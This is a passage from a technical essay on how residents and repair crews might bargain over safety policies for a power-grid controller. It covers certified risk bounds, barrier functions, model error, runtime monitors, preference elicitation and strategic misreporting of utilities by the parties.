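A party may also want a logarithmic scale because it is thinking about many systems at once. TU Delft gives the example of a car whose technical faults kill with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. An individual buyer may accept that risk, but with ten million such cars on the road, about 100 people would die each year. A party with this concern can write it into the requirement. Suppose an operator installs the same controller in 100,000 towns, and the party requires that no town have an accident during the year. If accidents are independent, the satisfaction probability is practically zero when the risk per town is 1 in 1,000, about 0.37 when it is 1 in 100,000, and 0.99 when it is 1 in 10 million. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million then provides about 63 per cent of the total gain on the linear scale,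 more than its share on the logarithmic scale.

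## Bargaining over certified bounds instead of true probabilities

Both the linear and the logarithmic scale need a harm probability for each policy. Software can compute it exactly for a small model with finitely many states, but a real grid has continuous quantities such as line temperature, and a neural network may choose the actions. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the exact probability of reaching a goal while avoiding danger is generally intractable in such systems, so researchers look for a bound they can compute. The parties then bargain over upper bounds on risk, and a policy with a loose bound looks more dangerous than it is.

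### What a verifier delivers

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The upper levels differ in ways that matter for a bargain:

- At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound, so the true probability within the model is at most the stated figure. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read and check.
- At level 8 it gives an estimate and a formula for how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.
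- At levels 6 and 7 the estimate is certain to be right only if the computer runs forever.

They argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Dalrymple's updated thesis for the ARIA programme also accepted level 7, provided the method searches for worst cases.

Sound bounds suit parties that distrust each other, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that was very hard to find. If they use an estimate that converges to the true value only in the limit, two parties that stop computing at different times get different numbers and cannot tell whose is closer.

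Simulation gives a statistical bound. If 1,000 simulated years contain no injury, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is at most 0.003, because a higher risk would produce no injuries less than one time in twenty. This confidence applies to each bound separately. Three policies and two parties need six bounds, and if each has 95 per cent confidence, we can be only 70 per cent confident that all six hold. Raising the confidence in each to about 99.2 per cent restores 95 per cent overall. Simulation also needs a probability for every event, so it cannot be used with a model that lists the crews' possible actions without their probabilities.

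### How a barrier function bounds a risk

A barrier function gives every state of the model a score of zero or more. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, a software toolbox, use these conditions:

1. Every unsafe state scores at least 1.
2. Every state in which a run can start scores at most η.
3. From any safe state, the average score one step later is at most β higher than the present score.

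The chance that a run becomes unsafe within N steps is then at most η + Nβ. If each run is stopped when it first becomes unsafe, the average score starts at η or less and rises by at most β per step, so it ends at η + Nβ or less. Unsafe runs end with a score of at least 1 and all other runs with a score of at least 0, so the share of unsafe runs cannot exceed the average final score.

In the earlier weekly model, a storm follows a calm week with probability 0.1, a storm week leads to an injury with probability 0.02, and the true risk over a year that starts calm is about 0.089. Let an injury score 1, a calm week 0 and a storm week s. The average score after a calm week is 0.1s, so β must be at least 0.1s. The average after a storm week is 0.02, so s + β must be at least 0.02. Choosing s = 0.02 and β = 0.002 gives a bound of 52 × 0.002, or 0.104. Slightly lower values of both give the best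 bound, 0.0945.

The slack is the gap between the bound and the true risk. Here it arises because the bound grows by the same amount every week, while the true risk grows only through runs that have had no injury yet. Over 550 weeks, the bound reaches 1 and the true risk reaches about 0.63.

If β is zero, the score never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of such certificates, which can also prove that a system eventually reaches a goal.

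### How tight the bounds are

With continuous states, the conditions become infinitely many inequalities. Engineers usually restrict the score to a polynomial, which lets a standard solver find the best one but loosens the bound. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) compares using a single polynomial for all time steps with using a separate one for each step. Its certificates give lower bounds on the probability of reaching a target safely. The table converts its best results without a time limit into upper bounds on the probability of failure.

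| System | Failure rate in simulation | Limit from one polynomial | Limit from one polynomial per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Aircraft | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Temperature of two rooms | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Temperature of three rooms | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

For three rooms, the single polynomial yielded no guarantee after nearly 90 minutes of computing, while the separate polynomials gave a bound within 0.03 of the simulated rate in 100 minutes. The bound also depends on the software. In some case studies, the StochasticBarrier.jl toolbox certified a safety probability of 1.0 for systems that its closest competitor certified at 0.

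Even a fairly tight bound can be several times the true risk when the risk is small. In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), one controller had a certified upper bound of 0.04 on its failure probability, but 6 of 500 simulated runs failed, a rate of 0.012. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound from those runs would be about 0.024.

Some slack comes from missing information, and a better proof can't remove it. Suppose engineers know only that a line's peak temperature averages 70 degrees with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of exceeding 90 degrees could be as high as 1/17, or 0.059. If the temperature follows a bell curve, the chance is about 0.00003. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) shows that, for this kind of problem and under some technical conditions, the best barrier-type function gives the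 worst-case probability exactly. To lower such a bound, the parties need better data about the weather or the equipment.

### When slack changes the choice

Suppose the verifier's bound for a party is a + bp, where p is the true risk, b is positive, and a and b are the same for every policy and for the fallback. On the linear scale, using the bound instead of p is only an affine change of the party's utility, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices stay the same, even if each party has its own a and b. On the logarithmic scale, a multiplier shared by every policy and the fallback cancels, but a shared constant does not.

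The weekly model comes close to this pattern. If the injury chance in a storm week falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the best bound falls from 0.0945 to 0.047 and the true risk falls from 0.089 to about 0.045. Policies that differ only in that chance would therefore have nearly proportional slack, but policies that work in different ways probably would not.

The next table shows the crews' risks on the grid with two invented patterns of slack. The residents' figures are exact.

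| Policy | True risk to crews | Certified, same slack for all (0.01 + 1.5p) | Certified, slack on B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Present system | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Nash choice | B | B | A |

In the last column, the crews' certified gain from B is only 0.03, so B's product is 0.07 × 0.03 = 0.0021, compared with 0.0036 for A and 0.0020 for C. The Nash rule therefore selects A, and the crews work under a true risk of 0.06, twice as high as under B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also switches to A. If the verifier cannot certify B at all, B's limit is 1, and it drops out of the bargain however safe it is.

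### When the fallback is uncertain

The fallback needs a lower bound on its risk rather than an upper one, because a party is certain to gain only if the new policy's highest possible risk is below the fallback's lowest possible risk. Suppose the fallback is the present system, whose risk to the crews is between 0.05 and 0.10, and policies A, B and C have certified upper limits of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08. All three limits are above 0.05, so no policy is certified to improve on the present system for the crews. If the crews insist on a certified improvement, the talks fail and they keep a system that may be more than three times as dangerous as B.

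Past accidents are unlikely to settle the question, because estimating a risk of about 0.07 with a 95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 wide takes roughly 400 years of records from similar grids. An engineer with a model of the present system can instead use a reach-avoid certificate to get a lower bound on its risk, by treating "an injury has happened" as the target to reach.

It may be easier to bound the difference between the two systems directly. Suppose the crews go out in somewhere between five and ten storms a year, and the injury chance per storm is 0.01 under the present system and at most 0.007 under B. This gives roughly the ranges above, with the present system's lowest risk calculated for five storms and B's highest for ten. But the number of storms would be the same under either system, so B is safer by at least 0.003 per storm, which is at least 0.015 a year with five storms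 and at least 0.03 with ten.

The number of storms then multiplies the crews' gains from every policy by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which policy the Nash rule selects. The rule still selects A because the limit on B is loose.

The disadvantage is that the verifier has to model both systems together under the same weather. This can double the number of variables, and the computation needed for polynomial certificates rises steeply with that number. The parties must also agree on which conditions would be the same under both systems. Crew behavior, for example, could differ if crews took more risks because they thought the new controller would protect them.

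Ammann's thesis limits harm relative to a controller that does nothing. This limit also compares two systems, but it is not enough for bargaining. The crews' gain is the chance that the new policy prevents an injury minus the chance that it causes one. If B prevents an injury in 8 per cent of years and causes one in 1 per cent, the gain is 0.07. A limit on the harm that B causes bounds only the second figure, so the parties would also need a lower bound on the harm prevented, measured against their own fallback.

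If the predictor in Bengio and colleagues' proposed guardrail overstates the odds of harm by the same factor whether or not the system answers, the error also cancels.

### Errors in the world model

Every bound so far assumes that the world model is right. Suppose the model fails in some years, for example because of a cyber-attack it leaves out, and that harm is then equally likely under every policy. If the model fails with probability f and harm then occurs with probability h, the true risk is (1 − f)p + fh. This is again a constant plus a multiple of p, so the linear Nash choice does not change.

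If the error adds 0.01 to every risk, including the fallback's, the linear gains are unchanged and the Nash rule still selects B. On the logarithmic scale, the rule selected C before the error was added, because C cut the residents' risk a thousandfold, from 0.10 to 0.0001. With the error, C cuts it only from 0.11 to 0.0101, a factor of about eleven. The Nash products become 0.145 for A, 0.193 for B and 0.090 for C, so the rule selects B. Adding just 0.0001 to every risk would also switch the choice. Few grid models are accurate to one part in ten thousand, so parties that use the logarithmic scale are relying on precision that the model probably lacks.

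The result changes if the error applies only to the new policies. Suppose the present system's figures come from long experience, while the model behind the new policies may fail with probability 0.001 a week. In the worst case, where every failure causes harm, a yearly risk of p becomes about 0.05 + 0.95p. The crews' risks are then 0.107 under A and 0.126 under C, both worse than the present 0.10, so only B remains. This caution favours the present system, although its operators also rely on a model when they expect next year to resemble the last.

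Errors can also affect one policy more than the others. Suppose B relies on storm forecasts to protect the crews, and the forecasts are less accurate than the model assumes, so that B's true risk to the crews is 0.05 instead of 0.03. B's product falls to 0.0035, just below A's 0.0036. An optimiser that searches a model for low-risk policies may well select ones that depend on the model's mistakes, so such errors deserve more attention than errors that are the same for every policy.

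A monitor can detect some errors after deployment. Giacobbe and colleagues describe one that watches a single stream of states and tests whether the certificate's score behaves as the proof requires. It works like a gambler betting against the certificate, with a starting wealth of 1. In their example, a robot climbs a hill, and the certificate assumes that it slips backwards on one step in four. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the assumption is right, the gambler's expected wealth stays the same.

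The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1/20 by Ville's inequality, a theorem about supermartingales. If the robot actually slips on half its steps, the wealth reaches 20 after about 34 steps on average.

On the grid, a monitor could check the frequency of storms or the speed of repairs each week instead of waiting for injuries. The parties would have to agree in advance what happens after an alarm. Dalrymple's updated thesis proposes a backup policy that is safe in a wider range of situations but performs less well. Ammann's thesis describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system. The parties should bargain over that combined system, because a false alarm can reduce performance and a real one may come too late to prevent the first injury.

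### Who gains from tighter proofs

The crews' requirement is probably harder to verify than the residents' because it depends on what people do in a storm, while the residents' depends largely on equipment. If the model lists possible shortcuts without probabilities, the bound has to cover the worst of them. Long periods also make verification harder. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian estimate that using a separate polynomial for each of H steps can take up to (H + 1)³ times as much computation as using a single one. For 52 weekly steps that is a factor of about 150,000, although the separate polynomials can be simpler, which greatly reduced the computation in their experiments.

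A party gains from tight proofs for the policies it prefers and from loose proofs for the policies it dislikes. In the example with slack on B alone, a tighter proof would halve the crews' true risk but raise the residents' from 0.01 to 0.03. The residents therefore have no reason to fund the tighter proof, and if they control the verification budget, they have a reason to spend it elsewhere.

A loose bound on a party's risk can help that party. Suppose the residents' certified risk is 0.05 above their true risk under every new policy but exact for the present system. Their certified gains fall to 0.04 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.0499 for C. The Nash rule then selects A instead of B, just as it would if the residents' present grid were safer. The residents end up with a lower true risk than under B because their requirement was hard to verify.

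It makes sense to spend verification effort where it could change the choice. Simulation can suggest where that is:

1. Simulate every policy to get rough estimates of the risks.
2. Apply the bargaining rule to the certified bounds and then to the estimates.
3. If the two choices differ, tighten the bounds responsible for the difference.
4. Stop when the bounds are tight enough to settle the choice.

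On the grid, A has the highest product under the certified bounds, but B has the highest under the estimates, so it is worth tightening the crews' bound for B. Lowering it from 0.07 to about 0.048 is enough to make B's product exceed A's, and proving a bound of 0.03 would not change the choice further. Tightening the residents' bound for C would not change it either, because even a proof of zero blackout risk would raise C's product only to 0.0020.

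Engineers can also design policies that are easier to certify. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together, because certifying a finished controller often means retraining it repeatedly with little guidance on what to change. Designing for certification changes which policies the parties can bargain over. If the residents' requirement is easier to certify, engineers may produce more policies that favour residents, so the parties should have a say in what the engineers try to certify.

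### Worst cases, midpoints or intervals

The main argument for bargaining on certified bounds is that nobody has to trust anyone's guess about the true probabilities. If the fallback's figure is reliable, each party also knows that it will gain at least its certified gain. A regulator can audit the whole calculation, and an operator whose favoured policy has a loose bound has a reason to improve the proof.

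The argument against bargaining over upper limits is that a party that cares only whether harm happens should value a policy by its best estimate of the probability of harm, not by an upper limit on it. On that basis, both parties' gains favor B. Using upper limits can therefore expose the crews to twice the necessary risk, even though the limits are meant to be cautious.

Suppose the verifier also proves that B's risk to the crews is at least 0.01, so the risk lies between 0.01 and 0.07. Using the midpoint, 0.04, would give B a product of 0.0042 and make it the winner. But the proofs don't show that the risk is more likely to be near the middle of the range than near either end. A policy that the verifier could not analyse would have a range from 0 to 1, and so a midpoint of 0.5, whatever its true risk.

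The parties could keep the whole interval. B's product then lies between 0.0021 and 0.0063, against 0.0036 for A and 0.0020 for C. C has the lowest product throughout that range, and the choice between A and B stays open. This shows which bound needs more work, but the operator still has to choose an option to deploy.

One way to decide is to minimize regret, the most that a choice could lose relative to the alternative. Choosing A could lose up to 0.0063 − 0.0036 = 0.0027 in the product, while choosing B could lose up to 0.0036 − 0.0021 = 0.0015, so B has the smaller regret. Dalrymple's updated thesis lists regret calculations among what a specification language should be able to express. The choice depends on the lower bound on B's risk, however. If the verifier could prove only that this risk is at least 0.03, the regrets would be 0.0013 for A and 0.0015 for B, and A would be the choice.

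It is probably most practical to use the certified bounds to decide which policies are safe enough to consider, then apply the bargaining rule to those policies using the best available estimates. On the grid, with the present system's risk established at 0.10, all three policies pass and the rule selects B. With 10,000 simulated years, an estimate of 0.03 would have a standard error of only 0.0017, so sampling error would cause little dispute. The parties would still have to agree on the probabilities that go into the simulation, including how often crews take shortcuts. If they cannot, the certified bounds may be the only figures they all accept.

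## Choosing a scale and testing whether it decided the outcome

Once the parties have agreed which probabilities to use, they still have to choose a scale for them. An operator who announces only the winner hides how much the scale contributed. A careful operator can proceed as follows:

1. Ask each party a few questions about its preferences, and pick the scale that fits its answers.
2. Apply the bargaining rule with plain probabilities for everyone, as a baseline.
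3. Repeat the calculation for every combination of scales the parties would accept, without changing the policies, the fallback or the probabilities.
4. Report which policy wins each time and how far each party's harm probability moves.
5. If the winners differ, question the parties again, choose a policy that does tolerably well under all the scales, or hand the decision to a body that has to answer for it.

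### Questions for each party

Four questions cover most of the choice of scale. It is best to ask them before the parties see the list of policies, because a party that knows the options can work out which answers help it.

1. Is a year with three injured workers worse than a year with one? If not, the satisfaction probability is the right utility. If so, the party needs a measure of size, such as expected injuries or hours without power. It should also say whether a 1 in 100 chance of ten injuries is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of one. If it finds the first worse, it needs a severity score that rises faster than the count.
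2. Is a policy with an injury risk of 0.045 as good as a coin toss between policies with risks of 0.03 and 0.06? If so, the operator can score a lottery by its overall harm probability. If not, the party judges the policy drawn, and its requirement should apply to every policy in the draw.
3. Is there a risk that no benefit could justify? If so, the operator should use that limit to remove policies from the list, then score the rest on another scale.
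4. Is a cut in risk from 0.01 to zero worth the same as a cut from 0.10 to 0.09? If so, the scale is linear. If the cut to zero is worth more, the party may want a logarithmic scale, and the operator should ask why.

A "yes" to the third question needs checking. If the union refuses any injury risk above 0.05, only B stays on the list, but the present system has a risk of 0.10. If the union would accept A's 0.06 rather than keep the present system, it is treating 0.05 as a target rather than a limit.

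The fourth answer also needs a check. Residents with a logarithmic utility would give up A for a gamble with slightly more than a one-third chance of C and the present system otherwise, even though the gamble raises their overall blackout risk from 0.01 to about 0.067. If the residents refuse, they probably have another reason to value the last step so highly, such as fear of a total grid collapse, and the operator can write that reason into the requirement.

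People answer such questions imperfectly. Zilberstein and colleagues learned each participant's preferences about heart transplants, then asked them to make ten more comparisons. The learned utilities predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 91.2 per cent if the researchers ignored errors of up to 0.1 in utility, so most mistakes concerned outcomes that were nearly equal in value. Answers this imprecise could not show whether A or B has the higher Nash product when residents ask for 25 years without a long blackout, because the two products differ by only 2 per cent. The researchers also excluded people who gave up partway. Those people had answered about eight questions on average, which is a reason to keep the interview short.

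### The baseline and the reruns

Plain probability is a good baseline because it needs only the verifier's figures. The table shows the results for the grid. "Both" means the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select the same option from the list, without lotteries. The rows on expected injuries and grid collapse rely on the extra invented facts given earlier.

| Residents' scale | Crews' scale | Rule | Policy chosen |
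|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability (baseline) | Plain probability | Both | B |
| Plain probability | Logarithm of harm probability | Both | B |
| No long blackout in 25 years | Plain probability, one year | Both | A |
| No long blackout in 25 years | No injury in 25 years | Both | B |
| Gains raised to the power 3 | Plain probability | Both | A |
| Gains raised to the power 8 | Plain probability | Nash | C |
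| Gains raised to the power 8 | Plain probability | Kalai–Smorodinsky | A |
| Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 0.06 | Both | A |
| Average over the worst 5% | Average over the worst 5% | Both | B |
| Average over the worst 2% | Average over the worst 2% | Both | None |
| Plain probability | Expected number of injuries | Both | A |
| Hours of safety margin | Plain probability | Both | A |
| Logarithm of harm probability | Plain probability or logarithm | Nash | C |
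| Logarithm of harm probability | Plain probability or logarithm | Kalai–Smorodinsky | A |
| Collapse counts as 1,000 long blackouts | Plain probability | Both | C |
| Plain probability | Certified bounds, loose for B only | Both | A |

The table omits penalty weights because they change an operator's score, and the operator is not a party to this bargain. The number of rows a policy wins means nothing, since anyone can add rows by adding scales. The useful comparison is among the scales these parties would accept.

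The operator should test those scales in pairs. In the table, changing the crews' scale from plain probability to the logarithm has no effect, but if residents score hours of margin, the same change switches the outcome under both rules from A to B.

The names of the scales will mean little to most residents and crews, so the report should describe how each choice would affect them. Over 10,000 years of operating such grids, B would lead to about 300 years with a long blackout and 300 with an injury. Compared with B, A would lead to 200 fewer blackout years and 300 more injury years, and C would lead to 299 fewer blackout years and 500 more injury years.

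### When the winners differ

Suppose the crews use plain probability and the residents hesitate between that and the logarithm, so that the Nash rule selects B or C. The operator doesn't need the residents' whole utility function. It only needs to know how they would answer three questions about gambles in which losing means keeping the present system:

- Would they give up B for a 57 per cent chance of A?
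- Would they give up B for a 29 per cent chance of C?
- Would they give up A for a 50 per cent chance of C?

Each percentage is a ratio of the crews' gains. The first is 0.04/0.07, or about 57 per cent, because the crews gain 0.04 from A and 0.07 from B. A has a larger Nash product than B exactly when the residents' gain from B is less than 57 per cent of their gain from A, which is also when they would take the first gamble. Residents who care only whether a blackout happens refuse all three gambles, because the overall blackout risks are about 0.049, 0.071 and 0.050, and B then wins. The interviewer can mix these questions with others about invented policies, so that the residents cannot easily tell which answers matter.

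If the residents remain undecided, the operator can look for a policy that does fairly well on both scales. The table gives each policy's Nash product on each scale as a share of the highest product on that scale. Shares are better than differences because they do not depend on the units of either party's utility.

| Residents' scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 73% | 100% | 41% |
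| Logarithm of harm probability | 67% | 61% | 100% |
| Lower of the two | 67% | 61% | 41% |

A has the smallest worst shortfall, although it wins on neither scale. This is a reasonable compromise if both scales are plausible. However, the method treats every scale on the list equally, so residents can move the choice from B to A, and cut their blackout risk from 0.03 to 0.01, just by getting the logarithm onto the list. The parties should agree on which scales to allow before they know the results.

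The last resort is to let a regulator or an elected council decide. A bargaining formula cannot consider everything that matters to such a body. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that every rule he surveys gives the same answer to any two negotiations with the same utilities and fallback, however much they differ physically. A council can ask whether the crews volunteered for storm work or whether better equipment would protect them. It must also give reasons that people can challenge. Ammann lists accountability and contestability among what institutions using verified systems will have to sustain.

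### Partial knowledge of preferences

A party may be able to give only a range. Suppose residents say that a total grid collapse is between 100 and 500 times as bad as a long blackout. The Nash choice changes from B to C at about 300, so the operator only needs to ask whether their figure is above or below 300. If their range were 400 to 1,000, the operator could select C without asking anything more. If they cannot narrow the original range, the operator can compare how each option does at its worst point in that range. B's Nash product is always at least 71 per cent of the highest available, compared with 61 per cent for C and 52 per cent for A.

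With several unknown weights, software can do the same thing systematically. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the software chooses the next question to shrink the remaining set. In simulations with six objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues found that 250 random questions had not determined the weights, while their method and a rival that minimises regret determined them with far fewer. These methods assume that utility is a weighted sum. The researchers prove that without some such assumption, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

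Another approach, from *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, uses a mediator instead of numerical utilities. The mediator starts from some proposal and learns which small change each party would like most, for instance by asking whether it prefers a new proposal to the current one. The mediator then adjusts the proposal by combining these changes, giving more weight to parties that are further from their favourite outcome. The result depends on how each party ranks the outcomes but not on the curvature of its scale.

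In one of the paper's examples, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. The first has a cost of x² and the second a cost of (x − 1)², and failure costs each of them 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick x = ½. Changing the first party's cost to x⁴ leaves its ranking of the options the same, but moves the Nash choice to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice to about 0.62. The mediator's method picks ½ in both cases.

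However, the method needs a measure of distance between outcomes. If the mediator worked with x² instead of x, the process would stop at x² = ½, or x ≈ 0.71. For lotteries over A, B and C, somebody would have to decide how far apart the policies are, and that decision could bias the result, as the choice of a utility scale does. A party can also gain by exaggerating. If the first party's true favourite is 0.3 and the second's is 1, the mediator stops at 0.65, but the first party can move the result to 0.5 by claiming that its favourite is 0.

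### Misreporting a scale

If residents know that the crews use plain probability, they gain by claiming to use a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold cut in risk counts equally. The Nash choice then moves from B to C, which lowers the residents' risk from 0.03 to 0.0001 and raises the crews' from 0.03 to 0.08. If the crews also claim a logarithmic scale, the Nash choice is still C. They would have to claim a steeper scale, such as the square of their gains, to return it to B.

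Lying about one's utilities works under any bargaining rule that depends only on utilities and the fallback. *Lying in negotiations*, an online forum post, points out that a liar who knows an honest party's utilities can get any outcome that some utility function would produce, by claiming to have that function. The remedies it lists include finding out what the other party really values, for example from its history, and keeping one's own utilities hidden. Neither suits a public decision very well. A regulator can study the residents' past choices, but it can hardly ask the crews to keep secret what they want from a safety rule.

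Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two parties who divide a single good by the Nash rule and can both misreport their utilities. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises the result: each party's best report is the least concave utility allowed, whatever the other reports. With one good, that is a straight line, so even a cautious party reports a straight line and the two split the good equally.

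Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied bargaining over several goods when preferences are unknown and the parties can report any concave, increasing utility functions. He showed that, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, an allocation is a Nash equilibrium of this reporting game if it would arise from both parties having equal incomes and trading at market prices. Kıbrıs extended the result to more parties and to goods that everyone shares, under some further conditions. These results don't apply directly to the grid, where the parties choose from a short list and have nothing to trade.

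One useful restriction is to allow only concave reports. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) shows that Crawford and Varian's result depends on this restriction. Without it there are many equilibria, and a party that can commit to its claim first has an advantage. The restriction excludes the logarithm of harm probability, which bends upwards as a function of the satisfaction probability.

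If the mediator accepts only scales that are linear or concave in the satisfaction probability, the residents' gain from A is at most about 1.29 times their gain from B, but A needs more than 1.75 times to win under the Nash rule. Their gain from C is at most 1.43 times their gain from B and needs to be 3.5 times as large. No permitted scale moves the choice away from B, so the residents have no reason to lie about their scale. They could still get A by demanding 25 years without a long blackout instead of one year, so the mediator has to fix the period as well.

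A simpler remedy is to impose one scale on everyone. *Maximin Relative Improvement*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, does this for a predictor that serves several groups of people. It scores each group by its reduction in risk from a baseline, divided by the largest reduction possible. Maximizing the smallest score gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which is B on the grid. Some parties will object that the scale doesn't match their real preferences. This objection is weak for a pass/fail requirement and stronger when the size of the harm matters.

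The alternative is to infer the scale from choices between concrete options. This makes lying harder, because a party has to keep dozens of answers consistent with the scale it is pretending to have. Lying is still possible, and people may do it even when honesty would serve them better. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people kept shading their bids even under rules that made truthful bidding the best strategy whatever the other side did.

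### Negotiating the limits themselves

The parties could also negotiate the numbers in the specification directly, without utilities. *Bargaining Over Bias*, another paper from the same conference, proposes this for the fairness of AI systems. System designers almost always set such numbers alone. Under the proposal, affected groups would instead negotiate a contract with three terms: a threshold for the disparity the system may show, a weight for harm, and an accuracy budget.

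The researchers compared four negotiation procedures in a simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. Their procedure uses medians to narrow the scope and then applies Nash bargaining. It reached agreement in every round, while a procedure that required unanimity never did. The stakeholders' total satisfaction under their procedure was 4.06, about 60 per cent higher than the 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone.

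The comparison is weak evidence about real negotiations because the stakeholders were programs and the score measures satisfaction with the contract rather than how the system affects people, as the paper acknowledges. The score is also a sum, which the Nash rule is not designed to maximise.

The median stage is still attractive because anyone can check it and because one extreme proposal among twenty barely moves a median. With only two parties, it loses that protection, since the median of two numbers is their average. If residents propose a blackout limit of 0.01 and crews propose 0.03, the median is 0.02. If residents instead claim to need 0.0001, the median falls to about 0.015.

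For the grid, negotiating limits lets residents and crews argue about figures that will appear in the specification. They can do this before any policies exist, which makes it harder to choose a limit to suit a favourite policy. But they may then agree on limits that no policy meets, such as 0.02 for blackouts and 0.05 for injuries, although a lottery that picks A with a probability between 50 and 67 per cent, and B otherwise, meets both on average. If a formula sets the limits, as in the simulation, it also needs a measure of how much each party values a stricter limit, so the parties must still choose a scale. People who haggle over whole packages of limits can avoid choosing a scale, but the outcome then depends on their skill and patience.
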